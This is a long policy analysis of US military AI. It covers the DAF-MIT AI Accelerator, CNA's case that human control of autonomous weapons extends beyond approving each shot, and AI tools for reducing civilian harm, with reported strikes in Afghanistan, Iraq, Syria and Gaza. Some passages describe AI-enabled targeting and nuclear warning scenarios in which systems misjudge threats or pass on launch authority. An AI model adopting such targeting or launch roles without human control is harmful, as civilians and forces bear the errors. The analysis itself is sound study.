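The forecast with the best score may not be the most useful. Suppose a storm of intensity 10 will hit either airfield A or airfield B, with equal probability. A model that predicts 5 at both has a total squared error of 25 + 25 = 50, whichever airfield is hit. A model that picks one airfield has an error of 0 if it is right and 200 if it is wrong, for an average of 100. The first model scores better. But if commanders move aircraft only when the forecast reaches 8, they will never move any based on its predictions. A forecast that gave each airfield a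 50% chance of a severe storm would be more useful than either.

Before using a new model, Air Force forecasters would therefore need to compare it with their existing forecasts, using live data and real decisions. A published dataset can help researchers without changing any Air Force forecasts. Download counts measure its value to science, so the Air Force needs a different measure of its own benefit.

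The space project also plans public challenges. Its researchers want to distinguish significant events from the routine movements of satellites, compare methods in a common scenario, and provide a standard software design that operators could adapt. The standard design is important because a winning program is of little use to satellite operators if it cannot accept data from their sensors.

Research like this requires a lot of computing power. Lincoln Laboratory has its own supercomputing center, and researcher Vijay Gadepally leads the laboratory's work on two related Accelerator projects. One develops programming languages, compilers and algorithms that let AI run faster on both new and old equipment. The other aims to make large collections of data cheaper to store and process. In the field, efficiency gains may matter more than another supercomputer, since an aircraft cannot carry one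 and the military keeps much of its equipment for decades.

### Military and civilian uses

Col. Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's director of the Accelerator in 2021, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that every project they chose needed both a military and a "societal" use. Weather forecasting easily meets this condition, as does a project on teams of robots that search disaster areas for survivors.

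The condition is a weak safeguard because almost any general AI method has some civilian use. A drone that can find an injured hiker under trees can also find a soldier hiding there, and the project on search robots already includes contested areas where satellite navigation does not work. A model that interprets satellite images could help after a flood or help choose targets. Hamilton's condition does not limit what the Air Force does with the results. Some current project descriptions also mention no civilian use. The one on high-speed flight, for example, covers only the design and control of the vehicles, though the same methods might help civilian engineers.

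Aiming to serve both uses has a practical benefit, because it favors general problems that researchers can discuss in public. This openness lets anyone find the faults in the Air-Guardian experiments, but it also lets rival militaries read the papers. That is a small drawback for weather data and a larger one for methods of finding and locating unknown radio signals, which the Accelerator also studies.

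Researchers could also decide whether to take part. When the program began, MIT's vice president for research, Maria Zuber, spoke of those "who choose to participate", according to Friedman. This protects professors who object to military work from having to do it, but not from having the Air Force later adopt their published methods.

### The record by 2026

In its official history, the DAF-MIT AI Accelerator credits itself with bringing "operationally relevant solutions and expertise" to the Air Force but names no tool that a unit uses. Air-Guardian, for example, is relevant to operations without being part of them. The program's most visible public results are papers, datasets, prototypes and trained people. To judge what the Air Force got for its money, an outsider would need to know which units use the Accelerator's tools, how often, and what they used before.

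Fundamental research often takes longer than six years to reach the field, so it would be unfair to call the program a failure for this reason. But its stated purpose includes rapid prototyping and moving research into operations, which papers alone do not fulfill.

The Air Force renewed its agreement with MIT in 2024 for another five years, and the Accelerator now has a colonel as its Air Force director and seven military project liaisons. The Space Force launched its own AI accelerator at Stanford University in May 2026, according to *Space Force to Advance Data-Driven Space Operations With Stanford-Based AI Accelerator* (Jamison, 2026). The new program covers autonomous space operations, the combination of data from different sensors, and computing in orbit, so it may compete with MIT and Lincoln Laboratory for some of the Space Force's future work.

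## CNA's case that human control is more than the trigger pull

CNA, the Navy's study center, has studied how people can control machines that can kill. Its main argument, made in 2018, is that having a person approve each shot is a weak safeguard, and that people can do more to prevent mistakes earlier, when they write policy, test the weapon and plan the operation. CNA has good evidence that this final approval often fails, but less evidence that the earlier work makes up for it.

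### The debate at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Their main worry has been civilian deaths. By 2018 about two dozen countries wanted a ban. Many others wanted some kind of human control but disagreed about what it should involve. In the strictest version, a person has to pull the trigger or activate the weapon for each attack.

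This rule is appealing because a person may notice something a machine would miss. At a 2017 meeting, one participant worried that an autonomous weapon would not recognize that an apparent fighter was mentally ill. In *Redefining Human Control*, CNA (2018) replies that American soldiers in Afghanistan did not always recognize mental illness either. Several times they lawfully killed people who seemed to threaten them and learned only later that those people were ill or impaired.

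Larry Lewis, who wrote the report, directed CNA's Center for Autonomy and AI. He wanted the UN talks to focus on preventing mistaken attacks, whether a person or a machine makes the final decision. His disagreement with the UN consensus is smaller than it sounds. A 2018 item in CNA's *Latest News* calls the consensus "too narrow" but describes it as favoring human control over the targeting process, which is close to what Lewis recommends.

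CNA's *Incorporating Autonomy into Warfighting* also warns that declining to explore these weapons would put American military dominance at risk. Lewis's conclusion was convenient for the Navy, which paid for the work, but that doesn't make his evidence wrong.

### Six mistaken attacks

*Redefining Human Control* describes six attacks in Iraq and Afghanistan, three on civilians and three on friendly forces. It draws them from press accounts and earlier military studies, many by Lewis. In a companion report, *AI and Autonomy in War*, Lewis (2018) explains that one such study examined several hundred incidents in Afghanistan to find out which operations harmed civilians and why.

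Before dawn on 21 February 2010, aircraft brought an American Special Forces team and its Afghan partners to western Uruzgan province to search an area. While the team waited for daylight, it received intelligence that enemy forces were about to attack. The crew of a Predator drone saw two SUVs driving toward the team and assumed they carried the attackers.

The drone followed the vehicles for about three and a half hours. The vehicles changed direction several times, a pickup truck joined them, and they stopped once so the passengers could pray. By the end they were about 12 kilometers from the team. Imagery analysts elsewhere were watching the same video. They generally described what they saw as less threatening than the Predator crew did, and they reported that children were present. But they could not talk to the team directly, so their reports went through the crew, and the team never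 learned about the children.

The ground force called in helicopters, which fired missiles at the vehicles and then rockets at the people. The pilots noticed that some of those running away wore brightly colored clothes, as Afghan women often do. They stopped firing and reported that they might have hit civilians. The attack caused 23 civilian casualties.

A Patriot air-defense missile battalion had moved into central Iraq to protect American troops from a threatened chemical attack. On 2 April 2003, two Navy F/A-18 fighters were near Karbala, flying back from a bombing mission over Baghdad. An early-warning aircraft tracked them and reported them as friendly. The Patriot system also tracked them, but it listed them as unknown and did not match its tracks with the friendly ones.

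The system then misclassified the leading fighter as a ballistic missile heading for the defended area. The operator did not check the track and had not been following the information that identified the aircraft as friendly. He ordered the launchers into "operate" mode. A few seconds later the system fired automatically, destroying the fighter and killing its pilot.

The other four incidents are shorter:

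| Incident | What the attackers believed | What misled them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kunar, Afghanistan, May 2011 | Four men, one armed, were preparing a fighting position | Metal sickles, no headscarves, and attacks every day the week before | One girl killed and four others wounded, all aged 6 to 17 |
| Afghanistan, February 2010 | A fighter was climbing out of a ditch with a weapon | An object in his hand, minutes after a firefight | A farmer killed |
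| Basra, Iraq, March 2003 | Iraqi vehicles were carrying rockets | A controller said no friendly forces were near | One British soldier killed, four wounded |
| Nasiriyah, Iraq, March 2003 | Only enemy forces were north of a bridge | Marines who did not know where another company was | At least 10 Marines killed |

These cases show that a human decision does not guarantee a good outcome. CNA reports that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that American forces inflicted in Afghanistan, and that friendly fire caused 19 of the 109 American casualties (17%) during major combat in Iraq in 2003.

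Neither figure separates errors that arose before the final decision from errors made at it, and CNA does not provide that split. In two of the six cases, Kunar and the ditch, the people who saw the targets misread them. In the other four, people or systems elsewhere had supplied wrong information or failed to pass on the right information. But CNA chose these cases as illustrations, so four out of six is not an estimate for all attacks. *AI Safety* (Lewis 2019) provides better evidence. It reports that in friendly-fire incidents, somebody in the force usually knew that the target was friendly, but the information did not reach the person who fired.

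Two of the cases also support the view that CNA opposes. In Uruzgan, the pilots' judgment stopped the attack before it killed more people. At Karbala, nobody approved the shot itself, only the change of mode, so a campaigner could use the incident as an argument for requiring a person to approve every launch. (The companion report tells it differently, with the operator approving the aircraft as a target.)

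### What changed in Afghanistan

CNA supports its case with evidence that civilian casualties fell when commanders changed what happened before an attack. In May 2009, an American operation in Bala Balouk killed at least 26 civilians by US estimates. The new commander of the international force, General Stanley McChrystal, then made protecting civilians a priority. Planners placed snipers in advance so that troops would need artillery or bombs less often. They also used surveillance to learn what civilians in an area normally do, known as the "pattern of life", so that soldiers would be less likely to mistake farming for an ambush.

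The force caused fewer casualties, with no apparent increase in its own losses or harm to its missions. Lewis attributes this largely to soldiers having fewer decisions to make in the heat of the moment. The explanation is plausible, but he gives no figures for the decline, and guidance, training and tactics all changed at once.

Restrictions in 2005, a directive in 2007 and a revision in 2008 did not prevent serious incidents, so early decisions alone don't protect civilians. According to the companion report, later directives improved because analysts kept studying incidents and telling commanders what was still going wrong.

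Drones show the risk of judging a weapon by its features. A 2013 study, also by Lewis, found that in Afghanistan the rate of civilian casualty incidents was ten times higher for drones than for crewed aircraft, even though drones had good cameras and precise weapons. CNA blames complicated command arrangements and poor information sharing, problems that also appeared in Uruzgan. It cautions that the result applies only to that time and setting.

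### An autonomous gun in the chain of control

Others had already proposed a wider idea of control. The International Committee of the Red Cross distinguished between control exercised in developing a weapon, in activating it and during the attack. The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof looked at the whole military process for choosing and approving targets. CNA goes further by including law, training and how a military buys its weapons. CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War*, a short summary of the companion report, states that "there is no such thing as an autonomous soldier or weapon".

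To see how the chain works, suppose the Navy wants an automatic gun to protect a harbor from explosive drone boats, and fishing boats use the same water.

1. *Law and policy.* Lawyers check that the gun can comply with the laws of war in a harbor. The Navy decides that it may fire at uncrewed boats but never at boats with people on board. (Because people supervise the gun and it defends a base, it may be exempt from senior review under Directive 3000.09.)
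2. *Design.* Engineers add a loudspeaker and a line that can tangle a propeller, so the system can try to stop a boat before firing.
3. *Testing.* Testers send fishing boats toward it at night and in rain. They discover that it sometimes mistakes low wooden boats for drones.
4. *Training.* Operators learn about this fault and practice spotting it.
5. *Rules of engagement.* The commander permits fire only inside a marked zone and only after a warning.
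6. *Planning and target development.* Intelligence staff record when and where the fishermen normally sail. Planners move the fishing lane away from the zone and put the sensors farther out. A boat traveling at 15 meters per second that the sensors detect at 1,500 meters reaches the 300-meter firing line in 80 seconds. If they detect it at 3,000 meters, the crew has 180 seconds.
7. *Engagement.* A wooden boat enters the zone in the rain, and the gun classifies it as a drone. The loudspeaker warns it. A supervisor has the remaining time to look at the picture and cancel the attack.
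8. *Assessment.* Analysts review every warning and shot, then change the earlier steps where necessary.

Under a trigger-pull rule, only the seventh step counts as human control. Suppose 1,000 fishing boats approach in a year, the gun misclassifies 2% of them as drones, and the supervisor catches half of these mistakes. The gun then fires on 10 fishing boats. If the new lane keeps 750 boats away, the gun misclassifies only 5 of the remaining 250. If the loudspeaker turns back 4 of those 5, the supervisor has an even chance of saving the last one. On average, the gun would then fire on one fishing boat every two years instead of 10 a year.

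This is the best case for CNA's approach, but the calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently. A storm could push boats out of their lane, blur the camera and drown out the loudspeaker at the same time, leaving a supervisor with a poor view as the only safeguard.

CNA also recommends a "crawl-walk-run" approach, in which militaries first use autonomous weapons where civilians are rare or easy to distinguish, such as under water or against missiles, and move to harder settings as they learn. This resembles the graded autonomy in IDA's roadmap. CNA's approach reduces the danger to civilians more than the danger to friendly forces, since Karbala was a case of air defense, one of the settings where militaries would start.

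### The fears that CNA rates as low risk

The companion report applies the same chain to the wider debate about AI in war. Lewis compares that debate to the safety rules at BP, whose chief executive required lids on coffee cups three years before the Deepwater Horizon disaster. He considers the operational risk low for four common fears:

- *AI will destroy humanity.* This would require general AI, able to handle many kinds of problem as a person does, which he considered distant if it was possible at all.
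- *Autonomous weapons are already unlawful.* Human Rights Watch cited a 2013 survey in which 68% of Americans with an opinion opposed them, and a clause in the laws of war appeals to "public conscience". Lewis replies that opinion about new technology changes quickly, as it did with telephones and computers.
- *Nobody will be accountable.*
- *Machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians.* He answers that some can do so in some settings, and that militaries should use them only there.

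He thinks militaries neglect risks that are more ordinary. An autonomous system out of radio contact can't receive the corrections people normally exchange when they misunderstand each other. Operators may trust a system too much, refuse to use it, or use it for the wrong job. He also lists biased training data and unsuitable tests.

Lewis also warned that AI could make targeting more opaque. He compared this to American "signature strikes" in Pakistan, which killed unidentified people because they behaved like militants. He wanted policy to prohibit using AI for such strikes. He added that governments were debating autonomous weapons but paying less attention to AI that helps select targets, which the Pentagon was already using in Project Maven.

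This second list has held up better than the first, and most of it reappears in the Pentagon's later testing guidance. Lewis's dismissal of general AI depended on a forecast, and one researcher he cites predicted that general AI was 50 to 250 years away. Lewis's other reassurances assume that military AI will consist of tools for specific tasks, but the Pentagon now buys general-purpose models.

### Advice to the Navy and on nuclear forces

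In 2019 CNA turned these ideas into an action plan for the office of the Navy's top officer. Lewis argues there that the Pentagon had taken concrete steps on AI ethics but not on AI safety, which needs engineers and people with experience of operations more than ethicists. His main recommendations are that the Navy should:

- convene a board to consider how it could use AI and what could go wrong;
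- run regular experiments with teams of people and machines, measure the results in detail, and use them to change its plans;
- work with companies and universities on bias, unpredictability and tampering, because it lacks the expertise to do this research alone;
- make one office or official responsible for managing the risks.

For autonomous weapons, the plan adds practical measures, such as arranging checkpoints to give soldiers more time to react and building warnings into harbor defenses. The recommendation on experiments is probably the most useful, because it would produce the evidence that CNA's argument lacks. The plan does not specify how many experiments the Navy should run or what result should stop a program.

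The State Department's arms control bureau asked CNA how AI could affect the risk of nuclear war among the United States, Russia and China. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) reviewed the literature, imagined the three countries' AI-enabled forces around 2035, and discussed them with experts in two one-day workshops. The study describes ways AI could change the risk but does not estimate how likely each is.

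Several of its scenarios leave the final decision with a person and still end badly. In one, engineers train a warning system with plenty of peacetime data but very little from crises. The system might learn that a massive cyberattack can justify a nuclear response. But during a war with thousands of casualties, the enemy might choose a cyberattack over missiles to calm things down. The system would wrongly treat the attack as an escalation and could recommend escalating in response. In another scenario, a leader asks whether an enemy nuclear attack is "likely". The system outputs "yes" because it calculates a probability just above 50%, but the leader thinks the attack is close to certain.

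Other scenarios have less human control. One AI system might pass launch authority to the most senior surviving official who can reach the forces, while another sends launch orders automatically. A fault in the first could then lead to an unauthorized launch, with little time to stop it.

McDonnell and colleagues also expect benefits. AI could make weapons more secure against accidents and theft, help forces survive an attack, give leaders more time to decide, and help them end a crisis. Better missile defenses or planning tools could raise or lower the risk, depending on who has them and how they use them.

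The study recommends safeguards specific to nuclear forces, joint work with the rest of the military on risks that nuclear and conventional weapons share, and basic research with other governments, companies and universities. The bureau's head, Mallory Stewart, opened a public discussion of the study in April 2023, according to CNA (2023). In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement does not cover the warning systems and advice a leader would use to make the decision, where McDonnell and colleagues find many of the dangers.

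### Who is responsible

Spreading control over many people can leave none of them responsible. Philosophers such as Robert Sparrow argue that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap, because neither the programmer nor the commander chose the particular killing. Lewis replies that narrow AI creates no such gap, because investigators would treat a mistaken attack as they treat a faulty missile, examining everyone from the operator up the chain of command. Whoever decided to use a weapon that malfunctioned would be responsible if they could have anticipated the fault.

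That condition is hard to meet because people often cannot anticipate a neural network's faults, as IDA's roadmap and the Pentagon's guidebooks explain at length. The Karbala shootdown shows a second difficulty, which is that responsibility can be spread across several people. CNA lists opportunities they missed to prevent it: planners had not set up safe corridors for returning aircraft, the crew of the early-warning plane had not worked toward a shared picture of the airspace, and the Patriot operators had not consulted higher commands. Each lapse may be too small to punish, since only intentional acts and serious negligence count as war crimes. The Navy could reduce the problem by naming a person who must sign off on each step, which goes further than the single point of responsibility in CNA's 2019 plan.

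It is also a mistake to infer from human error that machines would do better. CNA does not quite make this claim. It proposes that countries compare the rates at which autonomous and other weapons hit the wrong targets. If autonomous weapons prove safer for civilians, the laws of war might even require commanders to use them. (CNA has also proposed using AI to protect civilians in other ways.)

The comparison would be hard to make. If people attack the wrong target in 1% of engagements, an autonomous weapon would need 299 engagements without a mistake to support a claim that it does no worse, by the calculation used for IDA's roadmap. Those engagements would have to take place under comparable conditions, against an enemy that did not adapt in the meantime. Even a favorable result would not satisfy people who think it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill, and CNA explicitly leaves that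 question open.

### Ukraine, Gaza and the rules in 2026

CNA's cases also predate the use of machine learning in targeting. The Patriot followed programmed rules, and in the other cases people misidentified targets without AI. Recent wars provide more relevant evidence.

In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a program that rated how likely residents of Gaza were to be militants. The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people, and that the army relied on it despite knowing it was wrong in about 10% of cases. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts examine each target independently.

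If the officers' account is right, it strongly supports CNA's claim that human approval can be nearly worthless. But it also exposes a weakness in CNA's alternative, because the decisions to accept that error rate and allow such brief checks were also human control, exercised early in the process. A longer chain gives commanders more chances to protect civilians, but they can decide not to at each one.

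In Ukraine, both sides have used attack drones that can keep following a target after jamming cuts the radio link. The operator chooses the target but may be unable to call off the attack if a civilian appears. With these drones, the last human decision comes before the final seconds of flight, so it matters more that the earlier steps are done well. No one has yet published the kind of error-rate comparison CNA wanted for either war.

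The UN talks have moved toward the wider view. In 2019, the convention's members agreed on principles that allow for human control at various stages of a weapon's life. Experts have since negotiated text that calls for human judgment and control suited to the context, with limits on targets, area and duration. CNA was one of several advocates of this approach, so it is hard to tell how much its report contributed. The experts' mandate ends with a review conference in November 2026, the year by which the UN secretary-general wanted a binding treaty. The convention works by consensus, so a single military power can block a treaty.

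US policy still does not define the level of human judgment it requires. This leaves room for CNA's approach but makes the other safeguards more important. The 2025 cuts to operational testing weakened one of those safeguards, and a Pentagon team can waive requirements not set by law, apparently including those in Directive 3000.09.

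## CNA's proposals for using AI to reduce civilian harm

CNA's 2018 study of human control examined how to keep autonomous weapons from attacking the wrong people. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) asked whether AI could prevent some of the mistakes that people already make. They based their account of how these mistakes happen on years of casualty investigations. The AI functions they propose are plausible, but there is little public evidence that any has reduced casualties, and software that checks targets for civilians can also help a military strike more targets.

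### Two duties in the law of war

The law of war forbids militaries from targeting civilians and requires them to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians. A pilot who bombs a fighter's house without checking whether the family next door is home may comply with the first duty but violate the second.

Lewis and Ilachinski argue that governments at the UN talks on autonomous weapons had largely neglected the second duty because they mainly feared that AI weapons could not tell civilians from soldiers. If software can detect civilians near a target, the second duty gives a military a reason to use it. Marguiles (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, cites a stronger legal argument that the duty of "constant care" for civilians includes trying to use AI to inform the people who plan attacks. In June 2021, the United States and five other governments asked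 participants in the UN talks to look for ways that new technology could reduce risks to civilians.

### How civilians come to harm

The study draws on CNA's reviews of incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen. It gives the number of incidents as "several thousand" in one place and about 2,000 in another. CNA's 2023 update, *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation*, gives more than 2,000. Lewis and Ilachinski sort the causes of these incidents into two groups.

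*Misidentification* means that attackers mistake civilians for a military target. They may misread how people look or behave. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian casualties, describes a strike in Raqqa, Syria, in December 2016 that killed at least seven civilians. The US-led coalition had watched the building for six hours and wrongly concluded that the people were carrying weapons and wearing tactical vests. Attackers may also attach correct information to the wrong people, which Lewis and Ilachinski call misassociation. For example, a drone crew might follow a fighter's car, lose sight of it behind a building and then follow a similar car with a family inside.

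*Collateral damage* means that the target is valid but the attack also harms civilians. Commanders sometimes expect and accept this harm, but in the cases CNA reviewed, they more often did not expect it. In some cases, civilians were inside a building where nobody had seen them, or walked into the area just before the strike. In others, the weapon missed, damaged the house next door or set off explosives stored at the target.

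CNA's update divides these causes into 12 pathways and claims that AI could at least partly mitigate every one. That is doubtful for harm that a commander foresees and accepts, since better information may not change the decision. The sample also consists of attacks that went wrong, so it can show that crews misread speeding cars but not how often speeding cars did carry fighters. Developers need both kinds of information to build a program that warns crews about such mistakes.

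Still, investigating the causes of civilian harm has helped before. Lewis and Ilachinski report that civilian harm in Afghanistan fell by 20% in the first year after commanders changed their tactics in response to such analysis. The analysis also showed that forces had increased the total harm when they stopped firing warning shots. They had stopped because a few shots had hurt civilians, but this left soldiers with fewer ways to warn drivers.

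### Which AI function answers which failure

Lewis and Ilachinski list nine measures that AI could support. The table groups most of them by the failure they address. The last column is partly inferred from how each function would have to work.

| Failure | AI function | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians look or act like fighters | Build a fuller picture of normal civilian life, and prompt a pause when something doesn't fit | Usual movements of residents and aid workers |
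| The crew follows the wrong vehicle | Warn that the vehicle has changed | Continuous video sharp enough to tell similar cars apart |
| Civilians walk into the target area | Warn when new people or vehicles appear | Live video of a wide area |
| Conditions change after planners estimate civilian harm | Compare old and new images | Dated images of the same place |
| Nobody recognizes a hospital | Detect the red cross or red crescent | Images in which the symbol is visible |
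| Damage spreads beyond the target | Estimate effects on the whole area and adjust the weapon | Maps of buildings and infrastructure |

They also paired each of 33 types of AI application with each of 26 things a military can do to protect civilians, from planning a mission to compensating victims. They judged about 190 of the 858 pairs useful and took the large number as a sign of AI's potential. But the total rests on their own judgment, so it mostly reflects how many uses two experts could imagine.

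The matrix is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. Lewis and Ilachinski consider AI poorly suited to finding alternative tactics or arranging an operation so that troops need less force, because these tasks are too open-ended, yet their matrix assigns 11 AI applications to each. Both measures were among those that helped most in Afghanistan. Newer general-purpose models may be better at such tasks. RAND's *Bridging Tech and Humanity* (2023) argues that such models could make up for gaps in human thinking that lead to civilian harm.

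### The bridge that carried Raqqa's water

Lewis and Ilachinski note that militaries often overlook how a strike will affect water and electricity supplies. A Syrian case from outside their study shows what AI would need in order to help.

In February 2017 the Islamic State (ISIS) held Raqqa, on the Euphrates River. On the night of 2–3 February, air strikes hit a crossing known as the Old Bridge. According to Rappler, a local activist told Agence France-Presse that the strikes had destroyed a pipeline along the bridge that was residents' only water supply. Syrian state media also reported that an air strike had cut the main pipeline. The international coalition was suspected of the attack, but this was not confirmed, and DW noted that the coalition did not immediately respond. There is stronger evidence that the coalition carried out a second strike. Syrian Network for Human Rights' *International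 Coalition forces shelled al Mansour Bridge south of Raqqa city* (2017) reports that coalition missiles partly damaged the Old Bridge on 20 February, and the coalition's own summary for 20–21 February, reproduced in Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*, lists a damaged bridge near Raqqa.

A planner considering an attack on a bridge that ISIS can use to move fighters may estimate zero civilian casualties if the attack is set for three in the morning, when nobody is likely to be crossing. That estimate fails to count the people whose drinking water depends on the bridge, because they live beyond the range of the blast.

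Lewis and Ilachinski propose a "holistic collateral damage estimate", which treats the structures in an area as connected. They explain the idea with food webs. Ecologists have adapted the method Google used to rank web pages to find the species whose loss would cause the most other extinctions. Similar software could identify what else would stop working if a bridge fell.

The software needs data on the pipe's route, the number of people it serves, their other sources of water and how long a repair would take. Suppose the pipe serves 200,000 people who each need 15 liters a day, a total of 3 million liters, and wells and tanker trucks can provide 500,000 liters. Destroying the pipe would leave a shortfall of 2.5 million liters a day, enough for about 167,000 people. A planner who saw that figure next to the estimate of zero casualties might decide to crater the road leading to the bridge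 instead, provided the pipe does not run under it.

Most of this requires little AI. Once the pipe is on a map, an ordinary database can flag it. AI could help find unmapped pipes by searching satellite images, repair records and local news. CNA's update also describes a planned data-sharing system led by the US Agency for International Development (USAID). Aid groups and other organizations would report the locations of hospitals, waterworks and similar sites, and military computers could import them directly. The Trump administration dismantled USAID in 2025, so the system would have needed another sponsor.

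Good data might not have saved the bridge either. Philipps, Khan and Schmitt (2022) reported in the *New York Times* that bombs hit a large dam on the Euphrates on 26 March 2017, although it was on the US military's no-strike list. Residents of Raqqa knew about the pipe, and the coalition may have known too and decided that cutting off ISIS was worth the damage. If so, commanders might still have gone ahead even with better software to estimate the harm.

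### What existed in 2022 and what exists now

Some of the technology existed when CNA published the study. The Pentagon's Project Maven had been developing software to detect people and vehicles in drone video since 2017, and warning about new arrivals requires much the same ability. Australia's military had run field experiments on recognizing protected symbols, which Lewis and Ilachinski say showed the function was useful. But they knew of no standard tool that checked whether conditions had changed since planners estimated the civilian toll. They describe an Air Force program that coordinated the 2021 evacuation from Kabul as already helping civilians, but acknowledge that it used AI only minimally.

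By June 2025 the software company Palantir was demonstrating tools close to two of the proposals, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* One searches within a chosen distance of a target for schools, hospitals and other sites on the no-strike list or in other data. Another, which the Air Force uses, has an optional AI feature that detects civilians, including people passing through, and lets the user confirm or reject each detection. This account comes mostly from Palantir's engineers. A search by distance solves only part of the Raqqa problem, because it would find the pipe on the bridge if the pipe was in the data, but not a hospital four kilometers away that would lose its water.

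The functions also depend on what the sensors can detect. Crews miss red crosses partly because infrared cameras make colors hard to distinguish, and software using the same camera may miss them for the same reason.

Lewis and Ilachinski test their ideas on the strike of 29 August 2021 in Kabul, which killed 10 civilians. The crew thought an aid worker was a suicide bomber, and his family was in the courtyard when the missile hit. They suggest that a warning about people near the aid worker's car could have prompted a pause. But the Air Force's inspector general found that a lack of high-resolution video contributed to the mistake, as Marguiles notes, so software might not have detected the family either. Their other suggestion, a better record of civilian life, seems more promising. The car had been to the aid organization's office that day, and the US military had no process for treating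 such a visit as evidence that the driver was harmless.

Testers could first try a warning system on recordings of past strikes, including many that harmed nobody. If civilians walk into the target area in only a small share of strikes, even accurate software could give mostly false warnings, like the mine detector in IDA's roadmap. Testers could not tell from the recordings whether crews would soon ignore the warnings or accept a short delay each time.

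The Pentagon would therefore also have to compare units that have the software with units that don't. If 2% of strikes normally harm civilians and the software halves that rate, each group would need about 2,300 strikes for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A large air campaign could provide that many. The Pentagon would need a reliable count of the victims too, which is hard to get. Airwars lists one report of 7 to 10 civilian deaths from February 2017, but the coalition's review found no matching strike in the area.

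### More accurate strikes, and more of them

Critics worry that faster targeting will lead to more strikes and less careful checks. More strikes could increase total civilian harm even if AI made each one less likely to cause it. For example, if a force makes 1,000 strikes a year and 2% harm civilians, that is 20 harmful strikes. If AI halves the rate to 1% but lets the force make 3,000 strikes a year, the total rises to 30.

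The best evidence for this worry comes from Gaza. A *Washington Post* investigation, summarized in Air & Space Forces Magazine, found that after Israel's military had used up a list of targets compiled over years, it used AI to generate new ones and keep up the pace of its strikes. The military also reportedly raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept for each senior Hamas member from one to 15. It says that human analysts make the final decision and comply with the law. The higher limit would probably have increased deaths even without AI, so it is hard to tell how many were due to speed.

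The evidence from American operations is weaker. In Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, a US official who acknowledged using Maven to locate threats said the military had "more opportunities to target in the last 60 to 90 days". The military later judged it "more likely than not" that one strike had killed two civilians. This does not show that the software caused the deaths, or that the military would have carried out fewer strikes without it.

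But targeting without AI has often been slow and wrong. People in Raqqa died despite six hours of surveillance. In July 2016, before Maven began, American forces bombed what they believed were ISIS staging areas near the Syrian village of Tokhar and reported 85 fighters killed. Azmat Khan's investigation for the *New York Times*, reprinted by the Pulitzer Prizes, found that they had hit houses. CNA also argues that protecting civilians can make a force more effective, because a crew that attacks the wrong car has usually let the right one escape. But its evidence for this comes from changes in tactics and training, not from AI.

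CNA's functions could speed up strikes, although in principle they don't have to, since an alert that stops a strike cannot create a new target. Commanders often delay a strike until they are confident that no civilians are present. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that approval for a target in Syria could take more than 45 days in 2015, because some targets required complete certainty that no civilians would be harmed. He welcomes tools that would shorten the wait. Such tools would also allow more strikes, even if they only looked for civilians.

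Commanders may also treat the absence of a warning as proof that a strike is safe. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a study of moral responsibility, accepts CNA's proposals as an opportunity but cautions that working with AI may reduce people's sense of accountability. A military that adopts these tools should at least publish the number of strikes and the total civilian harm along with the harm per strike, since harm per strike can fall while more civilians die.

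### The Pentagon's civilian harm program

CNA's study was timely. Foreign Policy's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) summarizes a review for Congress released on 27 January 2022. The review, which RAND carried out with CNA researchers, found that dealing with civilian harm was almost always a part-time, secondary duty at the Pentagon. Lieber Institute's *An Improved Approach to Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2022) traces the Pentagon's action plan to 27 January as well. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had ordered an overhaul after the Kabul strike, and the Pentagon released the plan on 25 August, according to The Washington Times (2022).

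The plan called for better knowledge of the civilian environment throughout the targeting process, which is also the main remedy CNA proposes. CNA worked on both the review and the study, so it is hard to tell how much the study contributed. The Pentagon also set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to develop training and doctrine. CNA lists the center and the Chief Digital and AI Office among the sponsors of its work on civilian harm.

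Deptula doubts that tools from Afghanistan and Syria would help much in a war with China, when the military might have to attack thousands of targets a day. An unnamed defense official told the magazine that such speed would put civilians at much higher risk, and that jamming could send weapons off course. The action plan was supposed to cover large wars too, and the Pentagon asked CNA to help it prepare. The result was *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues, 2024).

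A March 2025 briefing by CERL (2025), which studies ethics and law at the University of Pennsylvania, cited press reports that Hegseth was moving to close the program and the center. CERL linked this to his focus on non-lethal programs that weaken readiness for war. If CNA is right that protecting civilians makes forces more effective, closing them would not improve readiness. But CNA is paid to study the subject, so it has an interest in making that claim.

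Both had roots in the first Trump administration, when Defense Secretary James Mattis ordered a review of civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. By mid-2025 the second Trump administration had tried to close the center but needed Congress to repeal the law that requires it, according to the unnamed official. The law protects the center's work less than its existence. Hegseth cut most of the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office, even though Congress had also created that office by law.

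## CNA's studies of Russian and Chinese military AI

The Pentagon also pays CNA to find out what other countries are doing with AI. The findings affect US policy on AI as well as war plans, because people who want to shorten tests or loosen human control often argue that America's rivals will not wait. CNA's largest public study of the subject, from 2021, covers Russia. Its researchers were right that Russia would not lead the world in AI, but they underestimated what it could do with consumer drones, cheap chips and other countries' models. Events have not tested CNA's work on China in a comparable way.

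### A map of Russian AI

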